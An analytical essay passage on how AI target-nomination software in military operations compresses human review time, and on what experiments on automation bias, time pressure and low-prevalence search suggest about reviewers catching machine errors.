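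The staff can also send fewer nominations to review. Raising the cut-off in the invented example from 60 back to 80 would remove 870 vehicles from the list and give the eight reviewers 11 minutes per check instead of 86 seconds. The force would lose 198 army trucks that it might have found, though it might not have been able to hit them anyway. If it has weapons for only 60 strikes a day, reviewers can start with the best candidates and stop once they have approved 60. A longer list just gives them more to choose from. A commander could also set a minimum time per check and accept the resulting limit on how many targets can be reviewed. With a ten-minute minimum, the eight reviewers could handle 144 targets a day.

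Letting targets lapse is another safe option for civilians, as long as the force does not attack lapsed targets. The force sets a time limit, and any target that nobody has approved by then drops off the list. The military drawback is that some of the lapsed targets will be real launchers that go on firing. The option also requires a commander who does not treat every lapse as a failure, which is difficult under a target quota.

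Asking fewer questions about each target reduces scrutiny, even though it can allow more time for each one. If the staff handling 400 targets a day drop the legal check and retrain the lawyers as analysts, the time per check doubles from 3.6 minutes to 7.2, but each target still gets 7.2 minutes in all and no lawyer looks at it. Dropping a question does no harm if it was redundant or if a computer can answer it reliably. Comparing coordinates with the no-strike list is a good candidate for automation, although a computer, like a person, will miss a clinic that isn't on the list.

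Approving targets in batches can be harmless or can remove the individual check entirely, depending on what the targets in a batch have in common. Suppose the 400 daily targets come in batches of 20. The reviewers then have 72 minutes for each check of a batch, or 3.6 minutes per target. If the batch is 20 trucks inside a fenced army depot, a reviewer can spend most of the 72 minutes confirming that the army uses the depot, and the answer applies to every truck. If the trucks are on 20 different roads and share only a score in the eighties, nothing the reviewer learns about one truck applies to the next. In the invented example, about six of those 20 trucks would be civilian.

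Lower-level approval changes who checks the target, and may give that person more time. A senior commander with six hours a day to approve 400 targets has 54 seconds for each. Splitting the list among five junior commanders with the same hours would give them four and a half minutes per target. But a junior commander may be fighting a battle at the same time, may have no lawyer nearby and may not know what other units have planned. RUSI warns that poor coordination, or delegation to the wrong level, could lead to failed missions, civilian harm or strikes on friendly troops. It also doubts that ministers would readily accept delegation. One British defence official told the institute that damage appears on social media instantly and ministers then face demands to account for it. RUSI thinks this will probably make ministers accept less risk, even as fighting conditions require more delegation.

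Software could also take over part of the review. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 article on peer review, describes a similar problem in academic publishing. Authors who use AI write papers faster and submit more of them, which has strained journals' review capacity and made their decisions slower and less accurate. The article proposes using language models as first-line reviewers, with human oversight and a right for authors to contest the result. The driver of a misidentified truck cannot contest a strike, so the comparison helps explain the problem in targeting more than it supports the same solution. A program that reviews targets would be most useful if it worked from different evidence than the program that nominated them, because otherwise both could make the same mistake.

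A force can also eliminate the queue of targets awaiting review by removing the human reviewer. RUSI describes a possible future in which a drone investigates something a satellite has detected and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no person involved.

### What happens to the time that software saves

Supporters of these systems reply that automation gives reviewers more time to think. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and "like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing it". *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. CSIS adds that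 analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Automating that work could save a lot of time without harming analysts' judgement.

Cukor's percentages are a round estimate by someone who helped create the replacement, but they help show where the saved time could go. Suppose a target used to take an analyst 100 minutes, 97 for gathering data and three for analysis, and software cuts the gathering to seven minutes. How the analyst spends the 90 minutes saved depends on how many targets they must now handle.

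| Targets per analyst, compared with before | Minutes per target | Gathering | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 100 | 7 | 93 |
| 5 times as many | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 times as many | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 12.5 times as many | 8 | 7 | 1 |

If the number of targets rises fivefold, the analyst has more than four times as long as before to think about each one, so the force gets more targets and better checks. If it rises tenfold, the extra targets use up all the time the software saves, and each gets the same three minutes of analysis as before. Any further increase leaves less time for analysis than under the old system. The limit depends on how much gathering time the software removes. If it removed all 97 minutes, an analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets before analysis fell below three minutes per target.

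Hart's goal of a more than tenfold increase with the same workforce would pass the turning point in the table unless the software removed nearly all of the gathering. Manson's book reports a bolder claim, which CSIS repeats. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If that meant 50 times as many targets per analyst, each target would get two minutes in total, less than the old time for analysis alone. The official may have meant only that the process is faster from start to finish, which would be little evidence of how long anyone spends thinking.

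A force can also use the time saved to cut staff, as in an American exercise where a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an earlier one with more than 2,000. The saved time then doesn't go into better checks.

Cukor was talking about people who assemble and interpret intelligence. A lawyer who receives a finished folder probably spends much less time gathering data, so the software saves the lawyer less time. If analysts use the software to complete 400 folders a day instead of 40, the two lawyers in the earlier example have 1.8 minutes for each folder instead of 18, even if every analyst has more time to think. To prevent this, the force would have to add lawyers as analysts' output grows, or limit that output to what the lawyers can handle.

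CSIS argues that the Maven system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can give the system tasks and validate the labels that the AI puts on images. It describes this validation as quick and straightforward. That shows that a person can reject a label, but not how long reviewers spend on each label or how many wrong ones they reject. GZERO Media, by contrast, describes operators clicking through AI recommendations with little ability to question them. Both accounts could be accurate if review varies between units, or within the same unit depending on how busy it is.

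Armed forces could measure how a new system affects review by recording, before and after it arrives, how long reviewers spend on each target, how many targets they handle and how often they ask for more evidence. They would also need to re-examine a sample of decisions, because a folder can be open on a screen without anyone reading it. RUSI hopes that militaries already assess their own operations in this way, but notes that such assessments require strong internal accountability and a willingness to discuss mistakes in public.

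## How time pressure changes a reviewer's use of machine advice

A reviewer who has two minutes for a target instead of twenty has to leave something out. They might look at one photograph instead of four, or skip the intercepted phone call that takes longest to read. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research which found that stress from haste narrows people's attention and reduces their working memory, so they make poorer use of the information in front of them.

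Software adds a second influence by giving the reviewer an answer before they have looked at anything. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer anchoring. People start from that answer and adjust away from it as they find reasons to, and in a hurry they may stop too soon. If the screen labels a warehouse as a rocket store and the analyst runs out of time before finding a reason to doubt it, the label stands, which can hide the fact that nobody finished the check. Without a label, the analyst would have no answer and would probably have to ask for more time.

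Experimenters have found that people under time pressure sometimes rely more on machine advice and sometimes less. Weighing a recommendation takes time, so a reviewer in a hurry might ignore it and keep to their first impression.

### Telling targets apart and saying yes

Signal detection theory, which researchers first applied to radar operators, gives separate measures of how well a reviewer can tell real targets from mistaken ones and how much evidence the reviewer wants before saying yes. A simple error rate combines the two.

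In the standard model, each folder leaves the reviewer with an impression of some strength. Mistaken targets leave an average impression of 0 and real targets an average of d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), but both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The further apart the two averages are, the less the curves overlap and the easier the reviewer's job is. The reviewer approves every target whose impression is stronger than a threshold, c. This gives two formulas:

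share of real targets approved = Φ(d′ − c)

share of mistaken targets approved = Φ(−c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The catch rate, the share of a system's wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, is 1 − Φ(−c).

Suppose that software nominates 100 targets, of which 80 are real and 20 are mistakes. The values of d′ and c below are invented.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Real targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Catch rate |
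|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough time | 2 | 1 | 67 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 84% |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 55 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 69% |
| Has enough time, under orders for more output | 2 | 0 | 78 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Hurried and under orders for more output | 1 | −0.5 | 75 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 31% |

Haste lowers d′ because the reviewer sees less of the evidence. The reviewer in the second row keeps the threshold halfway between the two averages, as in the first row, and approves 61 targets instead of 70. A commander who counted approvals would see output fall and might ask why. Orders for more output lower the threshold rather than d′. The reviewer in the third row can tell targets apart as well as the first reviewer but accepts weaker evidence, and so approves more than three times as many mistaken targets.

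The last two reviewers approve 88 and 89 targets, so the commander can't tell from the daily total which of them is short of time. More time would help a reviewer who can't tell the targets apart, but would do little for one who has learned that the staff wants approvals.

A machine's recommendation can affect both how well a reviewer tells targets from non-targets and the reviewer's threshold for approving them. If the software is accurate and draws on evidence that the reviewer had no time to examine, the two together may judge targets better than the hurried reviewer alone. But the recommendation may also lower the threshold. In most experiments the advice can point either way, so a participant who relies on it more will sometimes say yes and sometimes no. A target reviewer mostly sees candidates that the software has already selected, so relying on it more nearly always means approving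 more.

### Radiologists, luggage and simulated drones

Radiologists search complicated images for something they may not find, so studies of them offer some of the clearest evidence on how haste affects review without machine advice. In a 2015 pilot study, five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10 per cent) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (about 27 per cent) at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

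In another experiment, fourteen radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds and raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time but said they could not have kept up that pace. Hurried readers would miss more and raise fewer false alarms if they reported fewer findings of any kind. For target reviewers, the equivalent of a finding is a reason for doubt, such as a clinic's sign or washing on a line. A reviewer who finds fewer reasons for doubt will approve more targets, even if nobody has asked for more.

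These experiments were small. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, two reviewers of the research, Muroff and Berlin, found the same problem in many of the published articles, which rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. The effect of speed also depends on the type of image. According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, a 2019 paper on bowel scans, radiologists may be able to read a single X-ray quickly with little loss of accuracy, but speed commonly reduces accuracy on scans made up of many images. A target folder that combines drone video, phone records and old satellite photographs is more like a scan made up of many images.

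In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in simulated drone footage with help from an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

The first half of that result supports the military case for speed. People who had plenty of time and a very reliable aid tended to overrule it and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and did as well or better. But the follow-up paper *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) found that haste helped less when the targets were easy to find and people gained less by deferring to the aid.

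Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants plan which missiles to assign to which missions, and tightened the timing towards the end. Under pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often. But their overall way of solving the problem did not change significantly, so using automation more often does not necessarily mean handing it the decision.

In a later pair of laboratory experiments, people searched luggage X-rays for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone or with an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before they looked, the shorter time harmed performance as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came after they had inspected the bag, the shorter time harmed only the people working without an aid. In most conditions, people using the aid still did worse than the aid alone. The same lab then studied a simulated medical search. Rieger and Manzey's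 *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* starts from the idea that an aid might cancel out the harm that haste usually does to unaided searching. The luggage results suggest that it can, at least when people look before they get the advice.

### Aliens, tumours and aircraft

Swaroop and colleagues studied whether it matters if people see AI advice before or after making their own decision. They asked people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own logical rules, so participants needed no medical knowledge and everything relevant was on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time, with a short explanation. Some participants saw this advice before answering, while others had to answer first and could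 change their answer after seeing it.

The hurried group saw a 60-second timer that turned orange near the end, then red, and then counted into negative numbers. Participants could continue after it ran out, but a second clock showed how long they had left to treat as many patients as possible. The table gives average results for 316 people who worked for 20 minutes, with or without the timers. The best answer scored 1 and the second-best 0.5.

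| AI advice | Seconds per puzzle: no timer → timer | Average score: no timer → timer | Followed wrong or second-best advice: no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Before the person's own answer | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's own answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When advice came first, the share of poor recommendations that people caught fell from 59 to 41 per cent. Yet the average score hardly changed, because the AI was right more often than not and following it saved time. An organisation that measured only speed and overall accuracy would have called the hurried group a success, because it worked almost twice as fast and lost just 0.03 points. In targeting, the poor recommendations that people followed could be strikes on civilians, and a good average would not make up for them.

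An earlier version of the experiment, with 159 people, did not show this increase. Participants worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers, and followed poor advice 56 per cent of the time with timers and 51 per cent without, a difference that could be chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed. If the same happens in military staffs, reviewers who learn to hurry during a week of heavy strikes may keep hurrying in the quiet week that follows, and extra time alone would not restore the old standard of checking.

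Some participants followed the AI more than others throughout the session. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict this tendency, but how the same person had handled poor advice earlier did. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half who relied most on the AI raised their score from 55 to 70 per cent when they had to give their own answer first. That comparison was exploratory, so it is better as a reason for further tests than as a basis for assigning staff.

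Experts may be harder to sway than online volunteers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, which laboratories need before running certain genetic tests. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, this time with estimates from a real AI system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

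The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To find errors that the AI might have caused, the researchers used a cut-off of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted the cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off, but the AI's estimate and the expert's final one were on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7 per cent, and half of those cases were under the countdown. In another 29 cases, experts moved from the wrong side to the correct side after correct advice.

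Haste therefore did not make these reversals more common, but it seems to have made them worse. The final estimates of hurried experts who reversed their judgment to follow the AI were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 for unhurried experts who did the same. In a statistical model of all the aided estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on the expert's own earlier figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts with more years in the job relied on the AI less.

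Thirty-eight cases are too few to rule out a difference in frequency. Some may also have been ordinary inconsistency, since people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes fall on different sides of a cutoff without any advice, and nobody repeated the task unaided. The 7 per cent is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is not the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice.

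Of the recent experiments, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closest to studying a military population. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had either ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

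In the easier trials, participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI contradicted them in these trials, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for skill at the task, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an AI described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction.

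Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting a correct recommendation in about 45 per cent of the trials. That matters for targeting because the correct advice may be that an aircraft is civilian. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot it down.

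The experiment is better evidence about cadets than about time pressure, because every scored trial had a time limit and there was no unhurried group for comparison. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably explains part of the difference between the groups, but they did not test this. Cadets who have never worked in a targeting cell may also behave differently from officers who have spent months in one.

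People deferred far more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). In the second experiment, accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 65 per cent to 41 per cent.

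Participants had unlimited time to decide, but they could not look at the symbols again. Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has no more evidence to consider. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to model real military procedures, so their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for a targeting staff.

### Why the findings conflict

Studies disagree partly because experimenters shortened different parts of the task. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, while cutting the time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, also mentions earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to give up their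 first answer for the AI's. The quickest option is to keep an existing answer, or to take the machine's if there is none.

People are also more sceptical of advice when they already have an answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged pairs of faces and then saw advice that sometimes contradicted them. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice, though both choices were right. Showing the advice second can therefore lead people to reject good corrections as well as bad ones.

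Target reviewers usually see the advice first, because the nomination is why they received the folder. A staff could change this by asking one analyst to describe the building from the raw images before seeing the software's label, but that would take longer. In the alien experiment, hurried people took 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered before seeing the advice and 41 when the advice came first, so the safer order took about a third longer. A commander with a growing queue would be under pressure to drop this step.

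The gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants may be due in large part to how hard the answer was to check. The cadets could compare a wing with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to decide whether to fire from a fading memory of a symbol. Those who switched to the robot's answer had been less sure of their first answer (about 49 on a scale of 100 in the first experiment) than those who kept theirs (66). A gun in an open field is like the aircraft, since the reviewer can see what it is. A person whom software has flagged for a pattern of phone calls is more like the vanished symbol, because the reviewer may need hours to reconstruct why the pattern looked suspicious.

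The quality of the advice matters too, but reviewers in a war often can't judge it. Participants in the alien experiment could work out from the rules whether the AI was right. Holbrook's participants never learned whether they or the robot were right, and a target reviewer may not find out either if nobody inspects the site after the strike. Experience made the pathologists less dependent on the AI, but people learn much less about a machine's mistakes from experience if they never hear of them.

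None of these experiments reproduces the time pressure a targeting staff faces. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report on the pathology experiment, notes that real deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting and seldom from a time limit on each one. A countdown fixes the time for every case, whereas people with a queue can hurry through the easy ones. A queue also lasts all day and causes fatigue that a 20-minute test can't reproduce. The time limits themselves are plausible, though, since one Israeli officer reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza.

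Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, but they can slow a reviewer down only if the schedule allows it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis, participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions than the low-stakes group, although both groups were faster with the AI than without it. Holbrook's participants took their task seriously after a reminder that mistakes could kill children, but most still deferred to a robot whose advice was random.

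Advice can change how people weigh lives as well as what they believe about a target. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser on command exercises. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians, 48 per cent of the cadets shifted in that direction, and robot and human advisers had almost the same effect. Nearly all of those cadets changed position again when the same adviser recommended protecting civilians. The cadets were under no time pressure, and those who changed position after hearing a new argument may simply have been thinking it through. But if unhurried people shift this easily, the consideration a system shows first matters a great deal,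 especially when the reviewer has no time to look for the other one.

Experimenters have mostly studied one person at a screen, but several people normally review a target. A second reviewer helps most if they examine the evidence independently. If an analyst accepts the software's label and a lawyer then relies on the analyst, the lawyer has two recommendations that both rest on the same machine advice.

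### When rejecting a target takes more work than approving it

A reviewer's threshold also depends on how long each answer takes. Suppose a staff's software lets reviewers approve a target with one click but requires written reasons for a rejection, so that the people who found the target know what was wrong with it. At 3.6 minutes per check, the average for 400 targets a day in the earlier example, a rejection that takes ten minutes to write up uses the time for nearly three other checks, leaving the reviewer less time to scrutinize the targets that follow.

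A short calculation shows how this can change a decision. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a target is real, W the harm of approving a mistaken target, and M the harm of rejecting a real one. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and rejecting has an expected cost of p × M, so the reviewer should approve only when

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If approving a mistaken target is nine times as bad as rejecting a real one, the reviewer should be at least 90 per cent sure. Now add R, the trouble of rejecting, which the reviewer bears whether or not the target is real. The condition becomes

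p > (W − R) ÷ (W + M)

With W at 9, M at 1 and R at 2, the reviewer's threshold for approval falls from 90 per cent to 70 per cent. These figures are invented. An R of 2 means that the trouble of rejecting counts twice as much as losing a real target, a weighting no reviewer would openly defend. But the trouble is immediate and certain, while the people in the building are far away and the reviewer will probably never meet them. A staff could restore the 90 per cent threshold by making approval as laborious as rejection, for example by requiring reviewers to write down what they checked, but this would slow every approval and lengthen the queue.

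Blame, like paperwork, gives a reviewer a reason to approve. If a reviewer rejects a strike on a rocket launcher and the launcher fires the next morning, colleagues know whose decision it was. If the reviewer mistakenly approves a strike on a family home, the force may record it as a success unless someone investigates. Staff who answer for the number of targets they clear have another reason to approve, much as a unit in Vietnam had a reason not to hesitate when its commanders compared body counts.

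People sometimes lean towards inaction, however. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by doing nothing than for equal harm caused by acting. Holbrook's participants were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". A reviewer with no quota might therefore prefer to reject when unsure, at least if a target waits until someone approves it, because approving is then the act that could bring blame. If the target instead moves on automatically unless someone objects, as the principle "automation by default, human by exception" might allow, objecting becomes the act, and the same reluctance would make the strike more likely.

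Organisations can also build excessive trust into their procedures. Kahn and colleagues warn that personnel might have standing instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. If an analyst followed such an instruction, the mistake would be the senior officers' rather than a case of automation bias, and training the analyst better would not remove the instruction.

### Does fast procedure wear down restraint?

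The experiments measure whether reviewers judge correctly. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz are more concerned with how the work affects the people who do it. Renic studies armed conflict at the University of Copenhagen, and Schwarz is a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London. They argue that systematic, rapid killing erodes moral restraint even when a human approves every strike, so keeping "humans in the loop" offers little reassurance.

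Renic and Schwarz build on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against mass violence. Under authorisation, people act without feeling that they have made a decision, because an authority has made it for them. Routinisation breaks the work into steps, which leaves fewer moments when a moral question might come up and keeps attention on the details of the task. Through dehumanisation, victims lose their standing as people to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz think AI targeting encourages all three, because the reviewer defers to a system whose data and success rates they can't inspect, handles targets one after another in a standard format, and sees people as entries in a dataset. Renic and Schwarz add that people working with machines under time pressure tend to prefer action to inaction.

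In signal detection terms, they describe a threshold that falls without anyone ordering the change. They mostly apply a theory of atrocities to press reports about Gaza, and they give no measurements of reviewers over time. The claim about preferring action also fits poorly with the reluctance that Holbrook and colleagues observed. But participants in that study made only twelve decisions each, in a single session, with no superior waiting for results. Routinisation, if it happens, would take hundreds or thousands of decisions, so a short experiment could easily miss it.

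Defenders of procedure can reply that people without it are not reliably humane. A soldier whose friends died that morning may want to strike the first plausible target, and having to fill in a form on who else is in the building makes someone find out before anyone fires. The crew of the Vincennes killed 290 people because they were frightened and in a hurry, not because routine had dulled them. A rule requiring them to resolve the conflict between their own beliefs and their combat system's data might have stopped them. In Kosovo, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could turn the jets round over Belgrade because there was a chain of command to carry the order.

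Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take a position between these two. They agree that rules are not enough, because a system may correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss a reason not to attack that a person of good character would see. But they believe that people with well-trained judgement and some knowledge of a system's limits can use the system responsibly, even if they can't see how it works. They also describe judgement as a resource that can run out. On that view, routine procedure could save a reviewer's judgement for difficult targets, although a fast enough stream of targets would still exhaust it.

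Much of the dispute depends on what the procedure makes people do. Reviewers have more room for doubt if they must name the strongest evidence against each target than if they approve targets in batches. Renic and Schwarz could answer that an organisation devoted to speed and scale will cut steps that prompt doubt and keep batch approval. A force could test this on its own staff by mixing known mistakes into the nominations, at a steady rate and with no possibility of a real strike, and recording how many each reviewer rejects over several months. If reviewers caught a shrinking share of the mistakes while still having the same time for each target, that would be evidence for Renic and Schwarz.

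## Why a more accurate system may not make up for lost review

A force can answer worries about hurried checks by pointing to better software. If the system seldom makes a mistake, reviewers have little to catch. A simple formula puts that answer to the test:

wrong approvals = targets × system error rate × (1 − catch rate)

"Targets" here means the nominations that reach reviewers in a day, and a wrong approval is a mistaken nomination that they let through.

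Suppose an older system nominates 100 targets a day and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, the error rate reported for Israel's Lavender program. Reviewers catch half of the mistakes and approve the other five. A newer system nominates 1,000 targets a day and gets only 2 per cent wrong, but the same reviewers now have a tenth of the time for each check. They catch only a tenth of the 20 mistakes and approve the other 18. All the figures except the 10 per cent error rate are invented. The middle row of the table shows the result if reviewers still caught half of the newer system's mistakes.

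| Case | Targets a day | Mistaken nominations | Caught | Wrong approvals | Per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Newer system, half of mistakes caught | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Newer system, a tenth of mistakes caught | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 1.8 |

The share of targets with uncaught mistakes falls from 5 per cent to 1.8 per cent, but the daily number of uncaught mistakes rises from five to 18. Even with careful review, the higher volume would have doubled the number to ten, and the lower catch rate adds another eight. To get back to five a day, reviewers would have to catch 75 per cent of the newer system's mistakes, or its error rate would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent.

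Review still matters when the system is accurate, although each check finds fewer mistakes on average. Reviewers who catch half of all mistakes find one mistake in every 20 folders from the older system and one in every 100 from the newer one. A commander who looks at the results of an hour's review will see less reason to spend time on it. But if the catch rate drops from half to a tenth, there are eight more wrong approvals a day with the newer system and four more with the older one.

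The rate of wrong approvals per target is better for comparing two systems or judging the risk to the people in one nominated building. The daily count of wrong approvals is better for estimating how much harm a campaign does and how many strikes need investigating. Neither measures deaths, since a wrong approval may hit an empty shed or a full apartment block.

The conclusion can reverse if the number of real targets is fixed. For example, suppose an enemy has 1,800 rocket launchers that it cannot replace, and reviewers approve every real target. The older system finds 90 launchers a day, so the campaign takes 20 days and produces 100 wrong approvals. The newer system finds 980 a day, so the campaign takes less than two days and produces about 33 wrong approvals. The faster system therefore harms fewer people in total, provided that the force stops when the launchers are gone.

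The software may keep flagging mistaken targets as the real ones run out, especially under a target quota. If it flags 20 mistaken targets a day while the number of real ones falls from 980 to 80, its error rate rises from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, and reviewers who have learned to trust it may be slow to notice. The assumption of a fixed pool of targets also fits runways better than trucks or fighters, which an enemy can replace.

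### Why reviewers may catch fewer mistakes when there are fewer to find

A reviewer who checks 50 folders a day will meet about five mistakes if the software's error rate is 10 per cent, but only one if it is 2 per cent. The reviewer may be more likely to miss a mistake when mistakes are rare, as people did in a 2005 study of visual search. Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images that contained the item people were looking for from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of items that people missed rose from 7 per cent to 30 per cent.

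*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When items were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell the items from everything else (d′) did not consistently change. The threshold for reporting an item rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, which is very large, though smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

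Most of those experiments compared rare items with items that appeared about half the time, a much larger gap than a drop from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly in line with the gap between the two conditions, and estimated that an eight-point gap would produce only about a quarter of the average shift. Rarity alone would therefore probably not push a catch rate from half to a tenth, as in the worked example, and much of that fall would have to come from lost review time.

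The threshold shifted more when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Target reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report a rare category as it grew rarer. But expectations matter too. Other researchers changed people's thresholds by giving them false reports of how much they had missed. Even without feedback on individual targets, staff who hear only about successful strikes, or who are told that the system is 98 per cent accurate, may come to expect no mistakes.

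Some kinds of mistake are much rarer than the overall error rate suggests, and reviewers may be more likely to miss them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who is used to finding civilian lorries labelled as army trucks may still overlook a clinic in a former barracks that has been labelled as a military site.

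More time per folder may not fix this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one helped, which was inserting bursts of images in which the item was common and giving feedback on them, and it also raised false alarms. Other researchers have had some success with forced delays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than longer checks.

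Even a reviewer whose attention never drifts may sensibly check less as a system improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks AI drafts and wants to keep the total cost in working time as low as possible, including the time that others later spend dealing with missed errors. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. Above that,

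best checking time in minutes = 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a 10 per cent error rate, the best check takes about 12 minutes and catches 92 per cent of errors. At 2 per cent, it takes about four minutes and catches 58 per cent. Errors get through in 0.85 per cent of drafts either way. The better AI saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate, and if the staff use the saved time to handle ten times as many drafts, ten times as many errors get through.

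That result depends on how many minutes of review a missed error is assumed to equal, and nobody can sensibly set that number when the error kills people. If the number in the example were ten times higher, the reviewer would spend about 16 minutes on each draft at the 2 per cent error rate and catch 96 per cent of errors. A force that values civilian lives highly would therefore keep long checks even with a good system, unless its schedule left no time for them.

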